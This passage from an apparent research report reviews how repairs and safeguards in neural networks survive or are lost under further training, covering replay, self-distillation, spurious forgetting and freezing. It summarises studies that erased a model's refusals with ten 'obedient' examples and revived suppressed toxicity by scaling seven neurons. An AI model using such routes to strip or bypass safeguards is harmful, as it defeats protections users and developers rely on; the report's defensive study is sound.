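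Imitation training may be especially likely to damage a repair made earlier by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* found that imitation changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did in every layer, and suggests that these larger changes overwrite what the model learned from rewards. The *RL's Razor* results cast doubt on the size of the changes as the whole explanation, but both papers give developers reason to be careful about ending training with imitation.

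### Self-distillation from examples

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often a developer has only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with an example answer. The student sees only the question and writes its own response. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token of that response toward the teacher's:

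loss = average of KL(student given the question ‖ teacher given the question and example)

In practice they got better results with the two sides of the divergence swapped, and they updated the teacher slowly from the student's weights.

The method relies on a teacher that is good at the task and stays close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% with one. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model that had learned by imitation.

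The model also learned about natural disasters from 2025, which were too recent for its pretraining data. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after imitation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. When the model learned three skills in a row, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation but lost each one under imitation as training moved on to the next. Distilling from the original model on general prompts after imitation recovered only part of the loss.

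Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It scored lower than imitation on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to learn much from the example in its prompt, but four points higher at 7 billion weights and seven points higher at 14 billion. Models trained with self-distillation still lost some of their older abilities.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) makes a theoretical case for self-distillation. Under its assumptions, a model trained this way can still produce its earlier correct reasoning after later tasks, while imitation drives the probability of old reasoning that conflicts with the new task toward zero. *iSDFT* (2026) is less reassuring. It points out that ordinary self-distillation treats the teacher as the complete solution at every step. This favours new learning as strongly as possible, so any protection depends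 on the teacher staying close to the old behaviour.

### Experiments where on-policy training forgot

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies understated forgetting because they tested skills that were probably common in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again after it had trained on all five.

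| Training method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a later variant | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

GRPO lost about half as much accuracy as imitation, which supports the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but not that it solves the problem. CPO adds regularisation that penalises further movement in the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, and it needs no old data.

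A repair is more like the tasks in Luo and colleagues' study than the old abilities tested in *RL's Razor*, because the model has learned it recently and from relatively few examples. Luo and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to how further training might affect a repair.

They also dispute that divergence on the new task is a reliable warning sign. (They describe *RL's Razor* as crediting a KL penalty for the reduced forgetting, although its main comparison used none.) They prove that the loss of reward on an old task can't exceed

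range of possible rewards × √(answer length × average divergence per token / 2)

as long as one measures the divergence on the old task's prompts. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. That fits Chavan and colleagues' result, where a penalty on finance examples failed to protect other abilities. The bound is very cautious, however. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an average divergence of no more than 0.0002 per token.

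In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found more serious problems with SDPO, a close relative of the self-distillation method above in which the teacher is given feedback on the student's attempts. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a fixed teacher, SDPO raised mathematics accuracy from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, but accuracy fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Tool-use accuracy ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student's weights at every step, the fastest rate they tried, accuracy fell to almost zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

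Wang and colleagues think the teacher's feedback on every token is the problem. Any odd habit in the teacher's writing affects many tokens in each response, and the habit grows if the teacher also learns from the student. When they trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher at intervals instead of at every step raised accuracy from 34.4% to 55.0%. They didn't test the earlier method, so its three-skill result stands, but training on the model's own answers isn't enough to protect a repair.

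### Choosing examples for a repair

Bethune and colleagues drew their old text at random, so a developer can't use their 1% rule to work out how much replay a particular repair needs. A repair probably needs its own share of the training data. Suppose 1% of the training data is replay, and one replayed example in a thousand concerns the repair. A run of 10,000 steps with 32 examples per step uses 320,000 examples, of which about three concern the repair. Reserving 0.1% of the training data for the repair raises that to 320.

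Suppose an engineer edits a model to say that an agency has its head office in Lille instead of Lyon. The replay set should include many paraphrases of the question about the head office, because repeating one sentence hundreds of times invites the overfitting that Bethune and colleagues saw. It should also include questions whose answers depend on the fact, such as which station is nearest to the office. In the experiment on 2025 disasters, a model trained by imitation answered 95% of direct questions without errors but did worse on indirect ones, so replaying only the direct question may not preserve correct answers to the indirect ones.

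The set also needs similar cases whose answers should stay the same, such as other agencies that really are in Lyon. Without them, a model repeatedly trained on "Lille" might start giving that answer too often. Similarly, the set for a safeguard should mix refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation did the most damage to tasks moderately similar to the new one, while very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. After training on mathematics alone, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on a hard science test and from 81.6% to 74.5% on a logic test. A developer who can't replay everything might therefore start with repaired cases that resemble the new data but need different answers. This extrapolates from whole subjects to single repairs, so it is worth checking on a short training run.

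The replay examples should use the repaired model's answers, once someone has checked them. The developer should also keep some paraphrases out of training to use as a test, because if every test question is also a replay example, a good score may only show that the model has memorised those examples.

On-policy training can weaken the push to undo a repair, but it is not a substitute for these examples. The *RL's Razor* runs sampled 64 answers per question. If the repaired model outputs "Lyon" once in a thousand answers, a batch of that size has about a 6% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning therefore rarely gets a chance to reward the old answer, whereas training the model to imitate a document containing "Lyon" makes that answer more likely every time. But if the reward favours "Lyon" and the model does produce it, reinforcement learning will also bring the fault back.

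### What replay leaves unprotected

Replay only works if whoever trains the model next has the examples and wants to use them. Someone who downloads a repaired model may not know about the repair, and anyone who wants to remove a safeguard will leave out the refusal examples.

Replay also doesn't directly protect cases left out of the training data, and it can change the network's answers to them. In the two-weight network, the input (0, 1) initially gives 0.5. Training on tasks A and B together makes both correct, but it also raises w2 from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the answer to (0, 1). If 0.5 was the right answer, replay has introduced a new fault that a test on A and B won't find.

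Replay also does not keep the function in the repaired part. Suppose an engineer corrected task A by raising the weight w2 from 0 to 0.5, and the new data contain the input (0, 1) with the target 0. Training on the new data while replaying A moves the weights to w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. The network still answers A correctly, but the repaired weight is back at its old value and the answer now depends entirely on w1. Freezing w2 at 0.5 would keep the repair in place, but the network would then output 0.5 on the new task however long it trained.

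## The case that lost behaviour is often hidden, not erased

A network can fail a test of some behaviour while its weights still hold most of what the behaviour needs. Researchers call this *spurious forgetting*. If spurious forgetting is common, a repair that further training seems to have destroyed may take little retraining to restore. A fault that a repair seems to have removed may also still be in the weights.

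The earlier edit changed the model's answer for the location of an agency's head office from Lyon to Lille. The model scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose that after the edit, Lille scores 5, Lyon 3 and Oslo 1. Fine-tuning on facts about Norwegian companies then raises the score of every Norwegian city by 6, whatever the question, so the model answers Oslo, which now scores 7. The edit looks lost, but Lille still scores higher than Lyon, and subtracting 6 from the Norwegian cities' scores makes the model answer Lille again. If fine-tuning had also lowered Lille's score to 2, the edit would be gone, and the same subtraction would make the model answer Lyon.

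### Recovery by prompt or brief training

If a new prompt restores an ability without giving away the answer, that is the cleanest evidence that the ability survived. No weights change, so the model can't have relearned it. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) credits Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan with showing in 2024 that a different prompt can restore capabilities a language model has lost.

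Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), who coined the name "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used brief training instead. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. Its safety score, the percentage of harmful requests that do not get a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%.

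Zheng and colleagues find it implausible that a few examples could erase safety training that typically uses more than 100,000. They may be right, but restoring refusals with ten examples doesn't prove it. Refusing is a simple behaviour, and a capable model that had never learned it might pick it up just as quickly.

Their experiment with invented biographies is much harder to explain away. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers, then trained it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 planned steps.

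To test whether the facts were still in the model, researchers retrained copies of it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Knowing some people's invented birthdays doesn't help with anyone else's, so a model that had lost the facts in the other half would score close to zero. Copies taken from the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and copies taken from the end of that training scored 96%. At that point the model itself answered no more than about 20% of the old questions correctly.

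Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance depends on both stored knowledge and *task alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. The first 150 training steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had, which suggests that they were mostly undoing it. The model had learned the facts themselves before that, during pretraining.

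Two standard protections, elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection, did little to prevent this loss of access. With accuracy on the new people above 99%, accuracy on the old ones was 13% under either method, compared with 11% under ordinary training. Freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on the old people to 44%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

Freezing the six lowest layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat also kept it safe during the obedience training. Harmful requests succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% when only three layers were frozen and 99.8% when none were. Li and colleagues found that freezing only the lowest layers of the same model made things worse, but they trained it on ordinary examples. The best layers to freeze therefore probably depend on what the model learns from the new data.

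### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues asked whether training on new data alone can recover hidden facts. They also used invented biographies, and split the possible answers to each question in half. People in set A had answers from one half, and people in set B from the other. After a small transformer had learned both sets, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

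Recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new people, then declined slowly to 75%. This training included no examples from A. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly to 94% after 1,000 steps, without the early collapse.

At the lowest point of the collapse, 97% of the facts in A still had the correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's half. Answers from the other half were outscoring them, as Oslo outscored Lille. When the team subtracted the average change in scores across all the old facts about the same attribute, recall rose from 53% to 99%. In a simpler version of the transformer, without feed-forward blocks, recall fell to 12%, but 86% of the correct answers still ranked first in their half.

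A simplified model with two layers of weights shows how this can happen. All facts share part of their internal representation because the queries for them are similar. The new answers are concentrated in one half, so training pushes the signals for every fact, old and new, in a common direction that favours that half. A normalisation step then rescales each signal to a fixed length, so as the common part grows, the part that identifies each fact shrinks.

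Normalisation also explains the recovery. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of each signal that is specific to its fact. The shift grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

σ × m_shared − s × m_own

Here m_shared measures how much the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and m_own measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Early in training, the fact-specific parts point to wrong answers, so m_own is negative. With σ = 1, s = 2, m_shared = 0.1 and m_own = −1, the result is 2.1 and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, m_own becomes positive. At m_own = 1 the result is −1.9, so training removes the shift and the old facts reappear, which never happened without normalisation.

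The team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts and tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which the model had recalled beforehand. In one set of runs the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and in the other they were about real products and their manufacturers. To test whether the old facts survived, the team removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size.

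| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Most of the lost recall was therefore a loss of access, and the random control shows that an arbitrary edit of this size would not have restored it. But training brought back only some of it, and only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues think recall did not return with new facts about products because a product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training never removes it. The two kinds of new facts differ in other ways too, and this was the only pretrained model they tested. They also expect this recovery to be weaker on real data.

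Removing the strongest direction after 400 steps also lowered recall of the invented people from 90% to 40% and of the products from 100% to 66%. But the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% during ordinary training when product recall was also 66%, so the edit did more than undo some of the training.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, found a similar concentration in small image classifiers, where one to six output directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting. This makes a compact correction more plausible, but it doesn't show that the old knowledge survived, because erasing a skill could also change the outputs in only a few directions.

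### Recovering general abilities with HyperRepair

The previous tests mostly diagnose hidden knowledge. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, try to get lost abilities back in a usable form without retraining the damaged model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on twelve narrow tasks, one task per model, which damaged many of the models' general abilities. They then froze each model and attached a small side network, which reads its internal signals and corrects the last one:

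repaired signal = fine-tuned signal + λ × correction

The side network sets λ between 0 and 1 according to the prompt. Training pushes λ towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on questions from the narrow task, so that the correction doesn't interfere with the new skill.

Training a side network for every damaged model would be slow, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights instead. The hypernetwork is trained on nine fine-tuned models that already have side networks. Given the changes that fine-tuning made to a new model's internal signals on 150 general prompts, it generates a complete side network in one pass. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

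The main test used models fine-tuned for three tasks that the hypernetwork hadn't seen. HyperRepair raised their average score on fifteen general tests from about 82% of the original models' average to 93.4%, and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score on their narrow tasks. Qwen's general average was 63.3 originally, 54.0 after fine-tuning and 61.2 after the repair, so HyperRepair recovered about three-quarters of the loss. For Llama the averages were 57.1, 45.3 and 51.2, so it recovered about half.

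The averages also combine very different results. These are some of the scores for models fine-tuned to classify contract clauses:

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 51.4 | 53.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama, writing code (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
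| Llama, general knowledge (MMLU) | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

Qwen's mathematics score suggests that the ability was hidden, because the side network adds only about 0.13% to the model's size, which seems too little to hold so much mathematical skill by itself. Llama's general knowledge score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. HyperRepair failed to restore this knowledge, but another method might, so the result doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased.

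A higher score after repair isn't always evidence of recovery. Fine-tuning hadn't lowered the science score, yet the repaired model scored 14 points above the original. The side networks and the hypernetwork had trained on labelled examples from the same family of tests, so the gain was probably new learning. When Tang and colleagues gave all the damaged Qwen models one shared side network instead of a tailored one, the average general score fell by only 2.24 points, so much of the improvement didn't depend on what each model had lost. Testing the original, undamaged model with a side network trained in the same way would show how much of the improvement was new learning.

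### Faults that a repair only suppresses

A fault can also survive in a model's weights after training has removed it from the model's behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied this in GPT2-medium, a small language model from 2019. The researchers used a standard method called direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, then investigated what had happened to the toxicity.

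In the feed-forward part of each layer, every neuron has a key and a value. The key determines which signals activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the signal. If x is the incoming signal, k_i and v_i are a neuron's key and value, and f is the activation function, the layer adds

f(x · k_1) v_1 + f(x · k_2) v_2 + …

The team trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal signals, then searched for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the classifier. Many of these values promoted insults or swear words. Subtracting one of these values from the final signal lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so that value contributed to the behaviour.

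Preference training lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Small changes across earlier layers shifted the signal so that it activated those neurons less. The repair therefore worked by input drift, the term this report uses for one way that repairs fail. Freezing the toxic neurons afterwards would preserve the fault, and further training could reactivate it by shifting the signal back.

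Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Even a weak match then activated these neurons strongly, and toxicity rose to 0.458, close to its original level. The model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same. They did no further training, so the model can't have relearned toxicity from new examples. However, a tenfold increase is a strong intervention, so the result shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that the model was producing it exactly as before.

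Even when the neurons are deleted, the concepts they encoded can return if the new data make them useful, as the earlier experiments on bypass showed. A suppressed fault may return even without such data.

### Evidence of erasure and the never-learned control

Some forgetting seems to be real. In the biographies experiment by Palit and colleagues, the slow decline from 93% to 75% came from changes specific to each fact, which kept accumulating after the common shift had shrunk. In the stripped-down model, blocking the common shift throughout training prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45% of the old facts with the block and 51% without it. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the rest from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

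OLMo's results are consistent with this. After 400 steps of training on invented people, removing the strongest direction from each matrix brought recall to 70%, 17 points below where it began. Some of that gap may come from a common shift that one direction per matrix doesn't capture. A failed attempt at recovery can't prove erasure, because a different prompt or correction might have worked.

When a lost behaviour returns after brief training, the training might have uncovered it or taught it again from scratch, and the score rises either way. To tell which happened, an experimenter needs to give the same training to a control model that never learned the behaviour. Only a difference between the two models' scores is evidence that something survived.

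Suppose a model that has lost its safeguard refuses 99% of harmful requests after seeing ten refusals. If a model that never had the safeguard reaches 95% with the same examples, the earlier safety training accounts for only four percentage points. If that model reaches 10%, the earlier training accounts for 89 points.

The control model should match the tested model in size, general training and later fine-tuning, and differ only in the behaviour under test. Building such a control for a large language model takes a lot of compute, because removing a behaviour from its history may mean repeating the pretraining without certain data. When the behaviour is a safeguard, a version of the model from before safety training is an easier substitute, though its pretraining text may have included refusals.

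Invented facts avoid much of the problem, since a model can't predict a random birthday it has never seen. Zheng and colleagues also ran their half-and-half test on checkpoints from pretraining, before the model had finished learning the facts. These checkpoints are close to a control that never learned them.

Their test needs some changes for a knowledge edit, because retraining on the edited fact would teach it again. If an engineer made a hundred unrelated edits, a tester could retrain the model on fifty and see whether the other fifty return. The control would be a copy of the model that never received the other fifty edits but otherwise had the same training. If the model gives the new answers to those fifty questions and the control does not, the edits were still in the model's weights.

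The same comparison can show whether removing a fault is better than suppressing it. A tester would take one model with a suppressed fault and one that never had it, train both on a few examples of the fault, and count the training steps before the fault appears in each. If the counts are about the same, complete removal would give no extra protection against that kind of training, although it could still protect against prompts or small weight changes that reactivate a hidden fault.

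## Whether fixed weights keep a component's function fixed

Freezing a repaired component's weights preserves its output for any given input, but its inputs can still change during further training, and so can the way later layers use its output.

Suppose a frozen unit outputs 2·max(0, s − 1), where s is the signal that reaches it. In the case the repair was meant to fix, frozen neurons contribute 1.5 to s and trainable neurons contribute 0.5, so s is 2 and the unit outputs 2. Further training then changes the trainable neurons' contribution to −0.7. This lowers s to 0.8, so the unit outputs 0 even though its own weights haven't changed.

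The unit may also stay off. While s is below 1, a small change in s doesn't affect the output, so no gradient passes back through the unit to raise s again. The signal recovers only if training happens to raise it for another reason.

Changes in later layers can also change a component's function while its own weights stay fixed. For example, if a unit outputs 2 and training moves the later weight that multiplies this output from 1 to 0, the unit still outputs 2 but no longer affects the answer.

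### Cutting the connections into a frozen core

Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, argue that freezing a network's most important neurons fails by itself because of input drift. HOPE is a method for compressing trained networks by removing and merging neurons. (It is not Google's Hope architecture, a network design with almost the same name.)

The fine-tuning method DEFT uses HOPE to estimate how much the network would lose without each neuron. It freezes the neurons with the highest estimates, called the core, and trains the rest. Before training, it also zeroes every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one. It keeps connections in the other direction, so the trainable neurons can still use the frozen features.

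In the example, this cut removes the 0.5 that came from trainable neurons. The signal drops to 1.5, which halves the unit's output from 2 to 1. After that, training can't change the output for this input. If the frozen neurons had supplied a signal of only 0.8, the cut would have switched the unit off immediately.

Mobahi and Bartlett tested DEFT on small image classifiers that had learned 20 kinds of object and then learned to read house numbers. Over 20 such transfers, DEFT reached 89.8% accuracy on the numbers and kept 52.1% accuracy on the objects. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.1% on the numbers and kept 7.5% on the objects, while elastic weight consolidation reached 93.9% and kept 6.7%. Random guessing among the 20 kinds of object would score 5%.

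Freezing the whole network and training only a new final classifier kept accuracy on the objects at 63.1% but reached only 36.1% on the numbers. The 63.1% is effectively the original accuracy, because the test reattached the original classifier to an unchanged network. DEFT therefore lost 11 points on the old task. Since the cut prevents training from disturbing the core, most of this loss probably comes from the cut itself and from a similar cut, made at test time, between the trainable neurons and the old classifier. DEFT also merges similar neurons, but a reproduction in *What Should We Freeze?* without the merging still got 52.1%.

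### Isolated and exposed cores

The same paper also measured what the cut contributes. It calls a frozen core *exposed* if trainable weights can still affect the signals that enter it. If they can't, the core's computation stays the same for any given input to the network, as long as the normalisation does too.

The experiment used the same objects and house numbers, with 40% or 70% of the neurons frozen. These neurons were chosen at random, by DEFT's ranking, or by a new score called removal-value. For each choice, one version was trained with the incoming connections cut and another with them intact, at the same learning rate. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the old objects afterwards.

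| Neurons frozen | How chosen | Connections intact | Connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | At random | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 40% | DEFT | 6.2 | 13.9 |
| 40% | Removal-value | 6.7 | 18.5 |
| 70% | At random | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 70% | DEFT | 5.1 | 52.1 |
| 70% | Removal-value | 5.6 | 57.3 |

All versions learned the house numbers about equally well, at 80% to 82%. With 70% of the neurons frozen by removal-value, the network kept 57.3% on the old task when trainable neurons couldn't send signals to the frozen ones, and 5.6% when they could. The two versions had the same frozen weights and differed only in whether those signals were blocked. The remaining 30% of neurons trained freely in both, so overwriting of those neurons can't explain the gap.

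Cutting connections helps only if the core can do the job without the rest of the network. Removal-value estimates this from each neuron's capacity, c, which is the size of its outgoing weights multiplied by its typical activation. With N neurons in a layer and a total capacity of E, the score is

N × c / (E − c)

In a layer of four neurons with capacities of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first scores 4 × 6 / 4 = 6, the second scores 1, and the others score 0.44 each. A core chosen at random leaves out many of the neurons it depends on, so cutting the connections removes much of the old computation. With 40% frozen at random, cutting the connections reduced accuracy to chance.

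Another comparison counts against partial freezing. Training with nothing frozen, at a twentieth of the learning rate, kept 32.6% on the objects and reached 81.0% on the numbers. That beat every exposed core and every core with 40% of the neurons frozen.

A developer can also isolate a part by freezing everything that feeds into it, without cutting anything. Progressive networks use this approach, as does Lee and colleagues' experiment on the lower layers of language models. Freezing avoids the initial damage from cutting but leaves fewer of the original layers free to learn.

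### Why transformers leave the paths open

Isolating a part is harder in a transformer because its layers share a stream of signals, called the residual stream. A neuron receives the sum of the input's embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added to the stream, rescaled by normalisation. Cutting direct connections, as DEFT does, still lets earlier blocks affect the frozen part through the stream, but cutting the stream would also remove signals that the frozen part needs.

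*What Should We Freeze?* measured the sources of drift in the frozen neurons' incoming signals after the language model Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned with a frozen core. Attention blocks accounted for about 49% of the drift and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. Another 24% came from earlier frozen neurons, whose outputs had changed because their own inputs had.

If the paths can't be cut, the alternative is to freeze the weights that would cause the most drift, wherever they are. Changing a weight by δ changes the output it feeds by δ times its input. The paper's second score, drift-value, is therefore

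average squared input × squared effect of that output on the next stage

A weight with an average squared input of 4 and a squared effect of 9 scores 36. If its average squared input were 0.01, it would score 0.09, and training it would be fairly safe. Computing the score takes one pass through some sample data, without labels or gradients.

The clearest test trained DINOv3, an image model, to recognise objects from 3D point clouds. The learning rate was ten times the standard one, to make the model more likely to lose its old ability. Before this training, its accuracy on images was 72.8%.

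| What stayed frozen | Image accuracy | Point-cloud accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 87.1 |
| DEFT core, direct connections intact | 3.0 | 87.2 |
| DEFT core, direct connections cut | 4.4 | 87.2 |
| Attention | 9.7 | 88.7 |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 18.7 | 88.8 |
| Attention and the 35.2% with the highest drift-value | 44.0 | 88.2 |
| Whole original model, with new neurons added | 72.5 | 86.8 |

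DEFT's cut raised accuracy by 47 points in the small classifier, where 70% of the neurons were frozen. In this model, where about 40% were frozen, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The smaller gain fits the explanation that changes still reached the core through the residual stream.

The last row shows that an open path isn't always harmful. The added neurons wrote into the same residual stream that the frozen model read, yet almost all of the old image accuracy survived. A standard adapter of the same size kept only 37.3%. A model whose original weights all stay fixed can therefore keep nearly all of an old ability or lose half of it, depending on what the added parts do on the old inputs.

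Language models gave a similar but weaker result. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 150 invented facts and judged by its lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. That score fell from 57.7% to 26.3% with nothing frozen, to 35.6% with attention frozen, and to 50.2% with both attention and the highest drift-value weights frozen. Choosing those weights by EWC's importance measure instead gave 51.1%, too small a difference to show which method is better. The model recalled about 99% of the new facts in each case.

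These settings were deliberately harsh. With attention frozen, halving the learning rate reduced the remaining loss from 22.1 points to 8.8. This helps reconcile the results with Li and colleagues' safety-layers experiment, where most refusals survived even though six trainable layers came before the frozen block. A frozen component that follows trainable layers can keep its function if its input changes only slightly on the cases that matter.

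### Layers that depend on each other

A replacement layer has to work with the layers both before and after it. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found that even putting a layer back among retrained neighbours can fail.

They trained eight-layer image classifiers on 500 kinds of object, reaching 62.5% accuracy. They then froze the first few layers, reset all the later layers to random weights, and retrained those later layers on the same task. The frozen layers received the same signals as before, so their inputs could not drift. Later layers that worked well with the frozen ones were also known to exist, because the original network had them.

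When Yosinski and colleagues kept one or two layers, the network recovered fully. When they kept three to six, it ended up less accurate than the original, with the largest loss at four and five. They attribute this to features on neighbouring layers having developed together, so the later layers couldn't relearn their part alone. With seven layers kept, there was little left to relearn, so accuracy was close to the original again.

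The performance loss disappeared when the copied layers were trained too, but training them removes the protection freezing was meant to provide. The experiment used one type of network from 2014, so its results for specific layers don't carry over to current models. It shows that a component can become less useful to a network when the layers that use its output change, even if the component and its inputs stay the same.

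### Carrying weights into a changed network

While training OpenAI Five, an agent that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, developers kept changing its architecture and the information it received, so OpenAI repeatedly had to deal with mismatched parts. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) describes how OpenAI carried the trained weights across about 20 major changes (20 in the text, 18 in a caption).

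They require the new network to initially give the same output as the old one in every state of the game. Suppose the old network computes 3 × health + 2 × damage, and a developer inserts armour between the two inputs. Copying the weights by position would multiply armour by 2 and leave damage with a new weight. Matching them by name and giving armour a weight of 0 produces 3 × health + 0 × armour + 2 × damage, which always equals the old output. Training can then raise the weight on armour if that helps.

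In a large network, it is hard to find which weights each input affects. Raiman and colleagues automated this by tracking each named input through the old and new networks and comparing the resulting maps. When they added 12 inputs for each hero to the version that had played the world champions, the method transferred 98.68% of the weights and took about 38 seconds. Training from scratch took about two months, so they estimate that 20 restarts would have taken 40 months, compared with the ten months that training took with surgery.

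Surgery therefore shows that old weights can keep working inside a changed network if someone matches the connections exactly when the network changes. It doesn't show that they would keep their function if frozen, because the transferred weights kept training with the rest of the network. Raiman and colleagues leave for future work the problem of how to continue training without disrupting the transferred weights.

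When a repair replaces a layer, the same rule gives a useful check before training starts. The repaired network should match the original on every case the repair wasn't meant to change.

### Freezing one part changes what the others learn

Freezing can also change how much of a task the frozen part does. As in the earlier bypass example, suppose parts a and b add up to an answer that should be 1, so the push on each is 1 − a − b. If a learns faster and reaches 0.9 while b is still 0, the push on b is only 0.1. If someone instead freezes a at 0.3 with b still at 0, the push on b is 0.7.

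*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models that combine attention layers, which can access any earlier word, with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The models had two layers of each kind and 3.6 million weights, and learned to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank spaces.

To measure a layer's contribution, the team replaced its output with the output it gave for a sequence with a different digit. They then recorded how much the correct digit's lead over the wrong one shrank. If the lead falls from 5 to 1, for example, the layer scores 4.

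Without intervention, the recurrent layers came to do most of the copying. When the team froze them partway through training, the attention layers' score immediately rose sharply, and their gradients grew to about ten times their size in an uninterrupted run.

If the freeze began before step 125, the attention layers scored higher after the recurrent layers resumed training than they did under a permanent freeze, but they scored lower if it began later. Shen and colleagues think the earlier freezes put the attention layers far enough ahead to continue performing the task, whereas after later freezes the recurrent layers went back to performing it.

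These models were still learning the task, while a repaired model has usually settled into a division of work already. The step number also applies only to this experiment. But the team improved language models with up to a billion weights by freezing the recurrent layers early, so the effect isn't limited to tiny models. A developer who freezes a repair for one stage of training should test it again after unfreezing it.

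### Leaks in a freeze

A part of a network that a developer believes is frozen can still change during training. One cause is batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale signals by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread. Training updates both numbers from the data without using gradients, so a gradient mask doesn't stop these updates.

In the opening example, suppose s is the raw signal minus its running average, divided by its spread. With a signal of 4, an average of 2 and a spread of 1, s is 2. If the new data move the average to 3.2, s falls to 0.8 and the frozen unit switches off, even though no weight in the network has changed.

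Mobahi and Bartlett restored the saved statistics and the old classifier before testing the network on the old task. DEFT's 52.1% therefore applies to a network with its old settings restored, and it may not hold for one that has to handle both tasks with one set of statistics.

Normalisation also has trainable settings, a scale and a shift for each signal. In the same experiments, one method trained only these settings and a new classifier, with all the filters and other large weight matrices frozen. Accuracy on the old objects fell to 5.4%, close to guessing, even with the saved statistics restored. A freeze therefore has to cover these settings as well as the large matrices.

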